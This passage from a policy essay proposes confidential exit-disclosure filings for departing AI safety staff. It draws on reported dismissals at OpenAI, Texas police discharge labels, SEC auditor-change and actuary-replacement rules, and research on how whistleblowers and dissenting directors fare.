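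The episode's timing fits the definition of pre-emptive characterisation, since OpenAI's account of misconduct appeared a week before the researchers' letter. The timing is little evidence of motive, because OpenAI was responding to a newspaper story, and the researchers say they were not the newspaper's source either. The factual dispute is narrower than the public quarrel. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say it was still writing some of them. A dated copy of each policy would help a lot to show who is right, but outsiders have not seen one. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concluded from the affair that outsiders still hear about a developer's safety incidents only as far as the developer chooses to disclose them.

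### Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, the executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 over alleged sexual discrimination, led product policy as a vice-president. The *Journal* reported the dismissal about five weeks later. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI praised her in a statement, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026).

Before her dismissal, she had opposed a planned mode that would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations with adults. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that she had also raised concerns about the company's safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI denies any connection between her objections and her dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblower protection, point out how hard it would be to prove retaliation in a case like this.

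Her case is a weaker example of pre-emptive characterisation, because the accusation and her denial appeared in the same newspaper story. It more clearly shows how little a reader can conclude from an accusation and a denial without evidence. A discrimination complaint normally involves a colleague with a right to privacy, so even a company acting in good faith would keep the evidence to itself.

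The table assumes that a disclosure duty had covered both dismissals and that OpenAI had filed what it has said publicly or reportedly told the people involved.

| | Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Beiermeister |
|---|---|---|
| What a filing by OpenAI alone would have shown | Three dismissals, a pattern of breaking policies on sensitive information, and a denial that safety concerns played a part | One dismissal, an allegation of sexual discrimination, and a denial that her objections played a part |
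| What it would have left out | Korbak's role as METR's contact, the claim that policies were still changing, Wang's request to remove her access, Balesni's talks with senior executives, and possibly the Signal messages | Her denial, her opposition to the adult mode, her concerns about child safety, and how soon the dismissal followed them |

A regulator that saw only the top row would have two reports of staff misconduct and no obvious reason to look into either. Bare notices that four people who worked on safety had left would probably have been more useful.

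### Labels for Texas police officers

Until 2023, a Texas police department's verdict on a departing officer became an official record. The department had to report each departure to the state licensing agency, the Texas Commission on Law Enforcement, within seven business days, and the head of the department had to choose one of three labels.

| Discharge | When it applied |
|---|---|
| Honorable | The officer left in good standing, with no disciplinary action or documented performance problem behind the departure |
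| General | The departure was related to a less serious disciplinary investigation or a documented performance problem |
| Dishonorable | The department dismissed the officer, or the officer left to avoid dismissal, over alleged crime, insubordination or untruthfulness |

The dishonorable category is the most worrying one to copy for AI. An officer who refused an order on principle could receive the same label as one accused of theft. A manager would also see a safety researcher who refuses to sign off on a test as insubordinate.

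An officer who disagreed with the department's label had 30 days to petition the commission. An administrative judge decided whether the evidence supported the allegation of misconduct, and could order a correction. Most employees never get such a hearing. But a small department that had already lost the officer had little reason to pay a lawyer to defend the label, even though the officer's career was at stake. An officer could therefore get the label changed without the hearing establishing much about what had happened.

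In 2020 the staff of Texas's Sunset Advisory Commission, which periodically reviews state agencies, called the state's regulation of police officers toothless. The licensing agency relied heavily on local departments' judgements. A dishonorable discharge was serious enough to fight over, but officers did not lose their licence for a single one, so another department could still hire them.

A law passed in 2023 abolished the three labels. Departments must now complete investigations of alleged misconduct even after the officer has left, and must look at an applicant's earlier records when hiring. The state now focuses on the evidence rather than the employer's one-word conclusion. An AI law should do so from the start, particularly since safety staff have no licensing agency to hear an appeal.

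### Why lawyers prefer vague wording

An employer that gives a detailed reason for a departure risks a defamation claim. Defamation is a false statement of fact, made to a third party, that damages someone's reputation, and an accusation of misconduct at work is a standard example. Truth is a defence, but proving it may take a company years and a lot of money. Opinions are much safer because nobody can prove them false.

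Suppose a developer believes that a tester sent a confidential report to a rival. Its lawyers could choose from several versions:

1. "She emailed the May test report to a competitor on May 4."
2. "She mishandled sensitive information."
3. "We lost confidence in her."
4. "We have parted ways."

Each version is safer for the company than the one above it and less useful to a regulator. A regulator could check whether the email in the first version exists, but the fourth version would be true of almost any departure. A duty to state the reason would therefore push companies towards the bottom of the list even when they have nothing to hide. The leaver also cannot rebut "we lost confidence in her", because it contains no specific claim about what she did.

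A legislature could reduce the risk by making the filing privileged, which would prevent the departing employee from suing over it or limit when they could. An absolute privilege blocks the claim even if the company lied. In 2007, New York's highest court gave that protection to what brokerage firms write on Form U5, which reports a broker's departure. A qualified privilege protects the company unless it acted maliciously, which usually means that it knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Similarly, a hospital is liable for a report to the federal register of doctors only if it knew the report was false.

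Either privilege should produce more detailed filings. But an absolute privilege would remove a departing employee's main remedy against an invented accusation, and a company with a grudge could save its worst claims for the filing while keeping its press release mild. A qualified privilege seems better, though it would still let a careless employer escape liability for an honest mistake that ended someone's career.

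The privilege should cover the departing employee's statement to the regulator on the same terms, since a company can sue her for defamation too, and it has the larger legal budget. The privilege should not cover what either side tells newspapers.

### The auditor's letter

The American rule on changes of auditor avoids several of these problems by not asking for a reason at all. It is Item 304 of Regulation S-K, a set of SEC disclosure requirements for listed companies, and it works like this:

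1. Within four business days, the company announces that its auditor has resigned, declined to be reappointed or lost the job, and says which of these happened and when.
2. It states whether the board or its audit committee approved the change, and whether the auditor's reports for the past two years contained serious reservations.
3. It describes any disagreement during those two years, or since, about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if the two sides had not resolved it.
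4. It reports certain warnings, for example that the auditor had told the company it could no longer rely on what management said.
5. It gives the auditor a copy no later than the day of filing, and asks for a letter to the SEC saying whether the auditor agrees and, if not, where it disagrees.
6. It publishes the letter within two business days of receiving it, and should have it within ten business days of the original filing.

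Resignations and dismissals go through the same steps, so a company gains little by turning one into the other. The question about disagreements covers every disagreement in the period, whether or not it caused the change. If Marta's employer had to answer a question like this, it could not use her $150,000 raise as a reason to leave out the skipped virus test.

The SEC's instructions define a disagreement broadly. A difference of opinion is enough, even if nobody argued or the two sides later settled it. But early differences that disappeared once the auditor had the full facts don't count, and neither do differences between people below those responsible for the accounts and the audit report. The last condition has the same drawback as the executive-officer requirement for directors, so an AI law would need to drop it or set the level lower.

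The reply depends on the auditor being willing to contradict a former client. An audit firm has other clients, its own lawyers and a reputation to protect. It must also notify the SEC within five business days of the engagement ending, so the company cannot hide the change of auditor by failing to file. A researcher who has just lost her salary has none of these advantages.

Research suggests that these filings are informative when they report something specific, which they don't often do. *A Market Test of Investor Reaction to Disagreements* (Smith and Nichols, 1982) found that share prices reacted worse when a company disclosed a disagreement with its former auditor than when it changed auditors without one. *The Market Effects of Auditor Resignations* (Wells and Loudder, 1997) found that prices also fell when auditors resigned, so investors seem to learn something from who ended the relationship.

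Most filings contain no disagreement, though, and many give no reason for the change. A US Treasury advisory committee recommended in 2008 that companies explain every change of auditor, but the SEC has not required it. Burks and Stevens (2022), in *Opaque Auditor Dismissal Disclosures*, argued instead that the timing of dismissals can reveal trouble that companies leave out of their filings. Share prices measure what investors believe rather than the quality of an audit, so the older studies can't show that the disclosed disagreements were the important ones. Still, all three papers suggest, like the research on directors, that checkable facts about a departure are often more informative than the company's explanation of it.

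### The appointed actuary

A less well-known rule fits AI safety staff more closely, because it covers an individual who may work for the company. American property and casualty insurers must appoint an actuary, either an employee or an outside consultant, to give a yearly opinion on whether they have set aside enough money to pay claims. Like a safety tester, the actuary judges a risk that the company would prefer to be small.

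The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate their rules, covers the replacement of an insurer's actuary in its instructions for annual statements. If the board replaces the actuary who gave the previous opinion, the insurer must tell its home state's regulator within five business days. It then has ten business days to send a letter about any disagreements with the actuary in the previous 24 months over the content of the opinion, including its scope, wording and the quality of the data. The letter must cover both resolved and unresolved disagreements.

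Within the same ten days, the insurer must ask the former actuary in writing whether she agrees with its letter. She has ten business days to reply, and the insurer must forward her answer to the regulator. If everyone uses the full time allowed, her answer is ready 25 business days, or about five weeks, after the replacement. That could easily be too late for an AI developer that releases a model every couple of months.

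Two features of these letters suit AI well. They go to a regulator instead of the stock market, so an actuary can disagree with her former employer without announcing it to her next one. The insurer also has to discuss only disputes about the opinion it appointed her to give, not her general conduct.

The weak point is that the former actuary addresses her letter to the insurer, which forwards it. She therefore has to send any criticism to a former employer that may still be deciding on her bonus. The trigger is also narrower than the one for auditors. It refers to the board replacing her, so an insurer might argue that it does not cover an actuary who resigned. An AI law should have the regulator contact the leaver directly, and should apply however the job ended.

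### Adapting the rules to AI developers

Under both existing rules, the person who has left responds to a text that the company wrote. That makes it easy to simply write "I agree", and it encourages her to correct mistakes in the company's version instead of raising what it left out. A better design would have the company and the person who left answer the same short questions separately, by the same deadline. The regulator would then compare two independent accounts. The accounts would sometimes address different points, so each side would need a chance to respond to the other.

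The law could go further and let a departing employee file her statement first, sealed until the company files its account. This would show that she had not invented her complaint in response to an accusation. It works well for someone like Ruth, who gives notice and has weeks to write. It would have been useless to Korbak, who wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out after a meeting. To help people like him, the regulator would have to accept sealed statements from current staff at any time. The date on such a statement would be valuable evidence, but not proof, because an employee who expected trouble over real misconduct could file one too.

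Another proposal would let the company allege misconduct only if it had records that predated the dispute. This would stop a company from searching someone's old emails for a pretext after she objected to a launch. Taken literally, though, it would also protect an engineer who copied the model's weights on her last day, because any honest record of the theft would date from after the dispute began. The law should instead require the company to attach dated evidence, identify the policy it relies on, and say when and why its investigation began. A regulator could then give less weight to an investigation that began two days after a safety objection, but still consider evidence of a real theft.

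A duty to correct would require both sides to amend a statement when they learn that something important in it is wrong. Under such a duty, Hewlett-Packard could not have waited for questions before disclosing its dispute with Tom Perkins, and could have faced a penalty for the delay as well as for the original omission. The duty would impose little burden, but it would do nothing about statements so vague that they are always true.

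Finally, the law could ban companies from paying departing employees to agree on a statement. Otherwise, a developer could make severance conditional on the employee confirming its account, and the regulator would receive two matching statements, one of which the company had paid for. The ban should apply only to statements to the regulator, because a complete ban would hurt employees. Someone who has lost her job often wants a neutral reference and may give up some money or a legal claim to get it. The two sides could still agree on what to tell future employers, and the copy of the separation agreement attached to the notice would let the regulator check whether they had agreed on anything else.

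These pieces fit together in a fairly short procedure:

1. Within ten business days, the company files the facts of the departure, including how it ended and what work is unfinished. It also reports any difference of opinion with the leaver in the past 12 months about testing, safeguards, a release or the published account of a model's risks. It need not give a reason, but if it alleges misconduct, it must attach the dated evidence.
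2. By the same deadline, the leaver may answer the same questions. The regulator opens neither statement until it has both or the time has run out.
3. The regulator sends each side the other's statement, minus anything that would reveal a secret the recipient isn't entitled to know. Each has ten business days to reply.
4. Both must correct material errors promptly, and neither may pay the other to change or withdraw a statement.

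When the company answers the question about differences of opinion, it tells the regulator who objected to what, and some staff won't welcome that.

None of this controls what the company says in public. A law that barred an American company from discussing a departure with journalists would probably violate the First Amendment. A more modest rule could lift contractual restrictions on the former employee's reply. If the company publicly accused her of misconduct, it could no longer enforce a non-disparagement clause against her for answering the accusation, but she would still have to keep its technical secrets.

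### The Korbak dispute under this procedure

If the procedure had existed and the clock had started for all three researchers on Thursday, October 1, 2026, OpenAI's filing and the researchers' statements would have been due on October 16, and the replies on October 30. The first deadline accounts for the federal holiday on October 12.

If OpenAI had alleged misconduct in its filing, it would have had to name the policies, attach the versions in force at the time and say when its investigation began. The researchers would have received the full accusations in writing, which Korbak says he never did. They could have answered the rumoured board memo if OpenAI relied on it, and otherwise the regulator could have ignored the rumour. The Signal messages would presumably have appeared in the filing, six days before the *Journal* reported them, because OpenAI would have had little to gain from leaving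 out part of its own evidence.

Some of the dispute would have been easy to resolve. If Wang asked IT to remove her access to an executive's email, there should be a record of the request, and probably one of her message to the executive. Balesni's exchanges with his managers should show what he told them and which documents they had seen. The regulator could have asked METR what it received from Korbak and compared that with his instructions.

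The regulator would have found the disappearing messages much harder to assess. If nobody kept copies, neither OpenAI nor the researchers could show whether they contained secrets. The regulator might have asked Greenblatt, but he would have been describing his own conduct from memory. It could also have checked whether OpenAI had disciplined other staff for using Signal. The researchers' suspicion would look stronger if dozens of people used it freely and only these three lost their jobs, and weaker if OpenAI had dismissed others for the same thing.

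Even then, the regulator might not have learned why OpenAI acted, since executives, like departing staff, can have mixed motives. But it would have known by the end of October which facts were in dispute and which records could settle them. The public would have known less, because the filings would be confidential. The regulator could publish a short notice that both sides had filed and that their accounts conflicted, but anything more would raise the defamation problem again and expose the researchers to the attention they said they did not want.

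### What the company could fairly object to

A developer could complain that the procedure denies it a fair hearing. A sealed statement might accuse a named manager of hiding a test result, and the manager would not learn of the accusation until the regulator opened the statement. A regulator might also form a view of the company from several such statements, each too minor to justify a formal case that the company could contest. The round of replies addresses part of this complaint, provided that the regulator also lets the manager respond and draws no conclusion before then. The regulator should decide only whether to ask about safety and leave the lawfulness of the dismissal to a court.

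Ten business days may also be too short. An employer that suspects a leak might still be examining computers and interviewing witnesses, and a rushed accusation would be unfair to the departing employee. The law could let the company report that an investigation was continuing, as long as it gave the start date and filed the result within, say, 60 days. A company that announced its conclusions to the press before then would struggle to justify needing more time to tell the regulator.

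Someone who complains of discrimination, like the colleague in the Beiermeister case, has usually not agreed to let a safety regulator, let alone the person accused, read the complaint. For misconduct unrelated to safety or information security, the company should be able to file only a one-line description of the allegation and the date it received the complaint. The date is the most useful part, because a complaint that arrived before Beiermeister objected to the adult mode would fit OpenAI's account better than one that arrived a week afterwards, though neither would prove whether that account was true.

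The confidentiality objection is stronger, because a company may have to describe a secret to explain why a message containing it was dangerous to send to an outsider. EconoTimes reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during a pilot that ended on August 11. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR had not checked the fixes. A filing about who had discussed such weaknesses with whom could help an attacker if it leaked from the regulator.

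For material like this, the company could file a list of documents, with their dates and a general description, and let the regulator read them on the company's premises. The same arrangement would suit reports by the company's lawyers, which it normally doesn't have to disclose in court. Without a clause preserving that protection, showing such a report to the regulator might let the leaver's lawyers demand it too. The company would then have a good reason to stop its investigators from writing anything down.

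## Whether developers would hire fewer independent-minded people

Retitling, quiet settlements and careful wording all deal with people a developer already employs. A manager who wanted to avoid awkward notices could also start earlier, by turning down applicants who seem likely to cause them. An opponent of the duty could set out the argument like this:

1. The duty makes a dissenter's departure more expensive for the company.
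2. Managers can tell in advance who will dissent.
3. The extra cost is large compared with what the person is worth to the company.
4. The company can get the work done some other way, or do without it.
5. Therefore it hires fewer people like her.

If this is right, the damage would be hard to notice, because a safety team of agreeable people would raise few objections and have few troubling departures, which a regulator might take as a good sign. But the conclusion depends on all four premises, and some are much weaker than others.

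"Independent-minded" is too vague to test, so it helps to use signs that a recruiter could find, such as whether an applicant has criticised an AI company in public, resigned from an earlier job over a disagreement, or worked for an outside safety group. These signs are imperfect because they miss independent-minded engineers who have never posted anything and include people who signed an open letter because their friends did.

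A company also has milder options than rejection.

| Response | Example | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Not hiring | The company rejects a strong applicant who once criticised its safety record | Almost nothing, because rejected applicants rarely learn why |
| Hiring into uncovered work | It offers her a job improving the model's coding instead | A new employee, perhaps a well-known one |
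| Never promoting | It lets her run tests but keeps her out of release decisions | Who holds the senior posts, after several years |

Never promoting the tester is probably the most tempting of the three options, because the company keeps her skills. It would also do a good deal of harm, because she can't object at a release meeting she never attends.

### What a filing adds to the cost

Under the simple rule, only someone who resigns over safety causes a filing, so the duty makes only dissenters more burdensome to hire. A reason-blind trigger requires the same form for everyone who leaves, which removes much, but not all, of this difference between applicants. A regulator will ask more questions about some departures than others, and if the company has to list recent disagreements, the list will be longer for a person who often disagreed.

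Some departures already do developers serious harm without any filing. A confidential notice to a regulator would have added little to the publicity around Jacob Coxon's resignation letter. The duty would add much more to the harm from a departure that would otherwise have been quiet.

The hiring argument has a problem, because recruiters can most easily identify applicants who have criticised companies in public, and those applicants are also the most likely to leave publicly, with or without a duty. The duty does make a quiet dissenter's departure more damaging to the developer, but quiet dissenters have no record for a recruiter to find.

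The reply is only partly right, because a company can wait for a news story to pass but has to answer a regulator. If the regulator could demand test records or delay a release, even a famous critic's departure would cause the company more trouble than it does today.

### Spotting dissenters in advance

Unusually, China has required listed companies since 2004 to disclose how each independent director votes, which shows who dissents. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, by Jiang, Wan and Zhao, compares directors who voted on the same proposal, using 859 board proposals from 2004 to 2012 that drew dissent. Some of the differences between dissenters and other directors would have been visible on a CV. The odds of dissenting were nearly twice as high for lawyers as for a mixed group that included consultants, engineers and retirees, while people who ran other companies were the least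 likely to dissent. Directors with social ties to the head of the company also dissented less.

Chinese companies can also appoint independent directors who lack the usual certificate for the job. *Courtesy calls for reciprocity* found that these directors cast fewer dissenting votes and attended fewer meetings, as if returning a favour. A company could therefore make dissent on its board less likely by appointing such directors.

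Knowing an applicant's background would only slightly improve a developer's prediction of whether that person would dissent. Jiang and colleagues estimated that an extra ten years of age lowered a director's probability of dissent by about three percentage points, and that being in a first term, with reappointment still to come, lowered it by about five. Dissent also depends on circumstances. According to *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them had left. A recruiter cannot tell from a CV how an applicant will behave after a reorganisation.

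Well-known whistleblowers don't seem to have looked like troublemakers either. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. More than 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. They were typically middle-aged, well educated and doing well in a large organisation. Half of the 30 first raised the problem internally.

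The sample has no comparison group of colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing and kept quiet, so it can't rule out that the whistleblowers were already different beforehand. But it suggests that most of them would have passed an ordinary recruitment process.

AI developers might predict better than these organisations did, because the field is small, many of its researchers publish their opinions, and a manager can often call someone who has worked with the applicant. But this information would mostly help with people who have already objected to something. Many safety researchers are young and have never had to decide whether to object to a release.

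### Weighing the cost against the person

Suppose a manager thinks an outspoken applicant has a 10% chance each year of leaving over safety, compared with 2% for a quieter one. If such a departure costs the company $200,000 in lawyers' and managers' time, the outspoken applicant costs an extra $16,000 a year on average (0.08 × $200,000). That is about 3% of the $557,000 median pay for an Anthropic engineer that Ganz and Koch cite. A company would willingly pay that much extra for someone slightly better at the job.

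Now suppose the regulator's questions delay a release and the delay costs $20 million. The difference between the applicants rises to $1.6 million a year, nearly three times that salary. If the manager judges people poorly and the true chances are 6% and 4%, the difference is still $400,000 a year.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a threat to the release date might give a developer enough reason to reject a good researcher, while the paperwork alone rarely would.

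The best evidence on how employers respond when parting with staff becomes more expensive comes from American courts. Employers there could traditionally dismiss people for any reason or none. During the 1970s and 1980s, most state courts created exceptions, and because they did so at different times, economists can compare employment across states before and after each change. Autor, Donohue and Schwab (2006), in *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws*, did this with monthly data. Two of the exceptions are useful here:

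- The **public-policy exception** protects people dismissed for acts such as reporting an employer's wrongdoing or refusing to commit perjury. It had no robust effect on employment.
- The **implied-contract exception** applies when an employer has implicitly promised not to dismiss people without good cause, for example in a staff handbook. It could cover a company's whole workforce, and it reduced state employment rates by 0.8% to 1.7%.

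The first result is mildly reassuring, since the public-policy exception is the one that protects people who speak up. But successful cases were rare, so employers may not have worried about the exception. Total employment also doesn't show who got the jobs. If every company had hired a quiet applicant instead of an outspoken one, the figures would have been the same.

The second result should worry supporters of a reason-blind trigger. A rule that makes every departure more burdensome for the employer can reduce hiring in general, and a developer might respond by creating fewer safety posts. A notice is much cheaper than a lawsuit, but Autor and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the direct legal costs in California came to only about $100 per dismissal. Employers seem to have reacted more to the uncertainty than to these costs, and a new duty to report to a safety regulator would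 also create a lot of uncertainty in its first years.

Employers may also have become choosier. After four to seven years, the loss of jobs was mainly among older and better-educated workers, who are the most likely to sue. Autor and colleagues also cite Kugler and Saint-Paul, who found that unemployed people became less likely to be hired after courts limited dismissals. One explanation is that employers took unemployment as a sign of a bad worker once bad hires became harder to fire. If so, they relied on a crude signal, and a developer could treat a critical blog post the same way.

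### How people who object fare afterwards

Groups whose members have done nothing wrong can still reject a person who reports wrongdoing. In *Nobody Likes a Rat*, Reuben and Stephenson (2012) had 192 students play a game in small groups for nine rounds. Each player drew a random number and was paid according to the number they then entered into a computer, so lying was profitable. The other members saw both numbers and could report the group. If anyone did, each liar lost three times the amount they had added, and the person who reported earned nothing for it.

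In half the sessions, some players had to leave their group after every three rounds and needed a unanimous vote to join one again. Voters vetoed 70% of the candidates who had reported someone, compared with 48% of the others. Voters who had never lied also preferred candidates who hadn't reported anyone, perhaps because they thought they might be tempted to lie later. Turning people away could cost a group money, since groups of three had higher maximum earnings than groups of two. In the last six rounds, everyone lied every time in about a fifth of these groups, but in none of the groups the computer assigned at random.

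Students playing for about $23 are very different from a company hiring a researcher, and Reuben and Stephenson advise caution. They add that the effect could be stronger outside the laboratory, where groups can also expel people. But it should be weaker under an exit-disclosure duty, for two reasons. The company files the notice, so future colleagues have less reason to blame the leaver for it. And voters in the experiment knew for certain who had reported, whereas the next employer would not see a confidential notice.

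Companies choose their auditors partly by reputation. Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, studied what happened after an American audit office announced that a client had a material weakness, a flaw in its internal checks serious enough to let a significant accounting error through. Across 4,996 yearly observations of audit offices from 2004 to 2016, each such finding was associated with 2.2% lower growth in clients and 6.1% lower growth in fees over the next year. They left out clients that received a finding and then switched auditor, so the slower growth came from companies that the office had not criticised.

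The published version of the study has somewhat different figures, with 2.8% lower client growth and 4.2% lower fees, according to CSU College of Business' *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*. In the earlier version, the effect had disappeared by the third year and was larger when the criticised client was large.

After an office issued these findings, its remaining clients became less risky on average, which suggests that companies with poor accounts were avoiding it. If developers behaved the same way, careless companies would stop hiring blunt people while careful ones continued. The average effect across the industry could then look small even if the effect was large at the companies that most needed someone to object.

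The comparison with auditing is inexact. A company can replace one competent audit firm with another fairly easily, and a weakness in its accounts becomes public while the company is still the firm's client. An exit notice comes only when an employee leaves, and in the version proposed here only the regulator reads it.

Studies of Chinese directors conflict on whether objecting hurts a career. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters had 2.1 times the odds of leaving the board before their term ended, compared with non-dissenting colleagues on the same board. But within three years they had gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards. Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors’ monitoring affect reputation?*, followed 294 directors who had formally objected to company decisions between 2005 and 2010. Their average number of seats fell from 1.59 to 1.02 in two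 years. Term limits often end seats, but these directors also lost more seats and gained fewer new ones than directors who had not objected.

Jiang and colleagues' comparison is probably the better guide to what other companies thought of the dissenters. Directors tend to object at troubled companies, and Jiang and colleagues accounted for this by comparing directors on the same board, while Du and colleagues counted seats without adjusting for the company's characteristics. In both studies, directors who objected were more likely to lose the seat from which they objected.

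Du and colleagues also found that when a director objected, share prices tended to rise at the other companies where that director served. Investors apparently liked having such a person on the board. But at Chinese companies, controlling shareholders often choose the directors, and small investors do not. Similarly, a developer's customers and investors might value an independent safety team, but the manager who reads the applications is under pressure to get a release out and might not.

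Outside scrutiny can change what the job market rewards. Cao, Xuan and colleagues studied a Chinese experiment in *Governance by One-Lot Shares*, in which a quasi-official investor bought a few shares in selected companies. Independent directors there cast more dissenting votes, and directors whom the investor questioned went on to lose board seats. An AI regulator that took departure notices seriously might likewise make an obedient safety team a liability, though it would influence reputations less if it kept everything confidential.

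### Getting the work done another way

A company that turns an applicant down still needs the work done. Autor and colleagues cite two studies in which employers made much more use of temporary-agency workers soon after courts adopted the implied-contract exception. A developer could similarly turn to outside testers, which is one more reason for the duty to cover long-term contractors. It could also have AI systems run more of the tests. Developers would do some of that anyway because it is cheaper, but it would also let them avoid giving notice, since none is due when a company replaces one model with another.

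Leaving the post empty is riskier, because a company that stopped hiring testers could breach its own safety framework, which California enforces, or the staffing commitment in the EU's Code of Practice.

Supporters of a duty can also reply that good safety researchers are scarce, which is more convincing for some jobs than others. If only a few dozen people can design a serious test of whether a model helps with making a virus, a company needs even the outspoken ones. It will have many more applicants for a junior post running standard tests, and could lose almost nothing by choosing the quietest of five equally good candidates. Senior posts fall in between. They have fewer candidates than junior posts, but these include the company's own staff, and it has already seen how willing they are to object.

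### What developers' own hiring suggests

Developers have hired critics and people from external safety groups. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Anthropic hired him the same month. OpenAI hired Tomek Korbak, who had worked at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, from Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception.

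These cases show that a record of criticism or an outside affiliation doesn't automatically rule someone out. They are weak evidence about less famous applicants, and no evidence of how many people the companies turned down. Leike had also criticized a competitor, which a new employer may find easier to forgive. OpenAI later dismissed Korbak and Balesni, but the two sides disagree about the reason, so the dismissal isn't evidence about hiring either way.

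No developer made any of these decisions under an exit-disclosure duty, so the decisions aren't evidence of how a duty would change hiring. A duty might even attract more independent-minded applicants. Someone who doubts a company's promises might accept a job there if she knew that a regulator would write to her when she left. That is plausible, but it depends on applicants trusting the regulator, and a new regulator would have no track record.

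### Remedies aimed at hiring

The most direct remedy is to keep the difference in cost between applicants small. A confidential notice for every leaver partly achieves this. The law could also require the regulator to find a specific problem before a notice can delay a release. In the earlier example, that would bring the manager's calculation closer to $16,000 than to $1.6 million. But this requirement would weaken the duty, because a regulator that received Ruth's notice 22 days before a release would have only those 22 days to find the problem.

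A second remedy would require each developer to report how many safety posts it has, how senior they are, how long any have been vacant and how many contractors fill them. The regulator would already have the list of safety staff, so this would take little extra work. The figures would show whether a team was shrinking, or whether its members never attended the meetings where managers decide on releases. Publishing the totals would let applicants compare employers. Only posts that met the duties test would count, because otherwise a company could improve its figures by giving product managers safety titles.

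Counting posts cannot show whether the people in them are independent-minded. To measure that, the regulator would need a file on the opinions of everyone who applied, which many applicants would reasonably resent. The numbers would also be too small to prove much. Suppose a developer fills 12 safety posts a year, and a quarter of its equally qualified applicants have criticised AI companies in public. A fair process would hire three critics a year on average, but one or none in about 16% of years. A company that deliberately hired only one could blame chance, and the regulator would need several years of data to show otherwise.

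A ban on questions about past disclosures could give applicants some protection. Developers could not ask whether an applicant had reported a danger, answered a regulator's letter or appeared in a notice that listed a disagreement. The ban should also cover conversations with former employers, because hiring managers would otherwise put the same questions to them. It would help people who objected privately and want to keep that private, but not someone like Leike, whose criticism is public and easy to find.

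The ban should not stop interviewers from asking what an applicant thinks about safety. They need to know whether a tester would have the nerve to call a result bad, and an honest company may want testers who would. A narrow ban leaves room for abuse, since a manager can learn a lot from asking "Tell me about a time you disagreed with a decision". But an applicant can choose which disagreement to describe and would not have to mention a confidential report.

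The law could treat rejecting an applicant over a protected disclosure as retaliation, but this would be difficult to enforce because applicants seldom know why they were rejected. If developers had to keep interview notes for safety posts for two years, the regulator could inspect them and would catch a recruiter who wrote "too likely to go to the regulator". After the first such case, though, recruiters would probably give vaguer reasons, such as "not a good fit".

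## Whether the duty would silence the people it is meant to hear

Outspoken people who get through the hiring process can still learn to keep quiet. Under the reply procedure suggested earlier, a developer would have to tell the regulator about any safety disagreements it had with a departing staff member over the past 12 months. Staff and managers would know this when deciding whether to raise or invite objections.

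### Three chilling effects

Current staff might keep objections to themselves because an objection could end up in a filing if they leave. Suppose Omar tests safeguards at a developer with 60 safety staff, nine of whom leave each year. In January he writes a memo saying that a filter is too weak. If he leaves within a year, the memo goes into the company's filing. The chance of that is only about 15%, but his manager can't tell who the next nine leavers will be and may treat every memo as a future problem. Even if Omar doesn't fear the regulator, he could stop writing memos because he suspects that his manager, who recommends his bonus, would prefer not to receive them.

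Someone who wants to leave might stay, or leave as quietly as possible, because she expects future employers to learn about the filing. This fear would be reasonable if the notice were public and should be much weaker if it were confidential. But she may not believe that it will stay confidential, and in a small field a recruiter can ask her former colleagues. The 12-month limit also gives her a reason to stop objecting now if she plans to leave next winter and wants nothing awkward in the file.

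Managers might stop asking for written safety opinions, as Ines's manager did in the example at the start. This can happen without anyone being frightened, since a manager can sincerely prefer a quick conversation to a memo. The company then loses a record it might need, for instance when a new model shows a fault that someone noticed in the old one. A law could require everyone who tested a model to write a dated line before its release, saying whether they agree with releasing it. Managers could then no longer choose not to ask, but if 11 testers agreed and one didn't, the dissenter would stand out.

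The duty could also give people a protected occasion to speak. A leaver who answers a letter that the regulator sends to everyone who leaves is doing something closer to filling in a form than making an accusation, as she would by contacting the regulator unprompted. The letter also spares her from having to find the right office or decide whether her worry is serious enough. Someone like Marta, who left for several reasons and would never have called herself a whistleblower, might well mention the skipped virus test if asked.

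The duty could therefore produce more speech or less, depending on how many people it prompts to speak and how many it frightens into silence. No AI regulator has tried such a duty, but regulators of lawyers and nuclear plants have faced versions of the same problem.

### Lawyers who would have had to tell the SEC

After the Enron scandal, Congress ordered the SEC to set standards for lawyers who represent listed companies. The SEC's rules require a lawyer who finds evidence of a serious violation to report it to the company's chief legal officer and, if the response is inadequate, to the board or a committee of its independent directors. In November 2002 the SEC proposed a further step, which lawyers called a noisy withdrawal. If the directors also did nothing, an outside lawyer would have to stop representing the company and tell the SEC within one business day that she had withdrawn for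 "professional considerations". She would also have to disown any filed document she had helped prepare and believed might be false.

A lawyer would have used this discreet-sounding wording in such a notice only after she had reported a serious violation and received no proper answer, so the SEC would have known roughly what it meant. Bland language protects the person who uses it only if people with nothing to report use it too.

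The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) reports that more commenters opposed the proposal than supported it. The American Bar Association warned that it would divide lawyers' loyalties and damage clients' trust. The Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society, which insures law firms, argued that clients would keep lawyers out of meetings where they might hear about a violation. The proposal would then defeat its own purpose, because lawyers would learn of fewer violations and prevent fewer. A D.C. Bar section whose members advise listed companies objected that the proposal also went far beyond what Congress had asked for.

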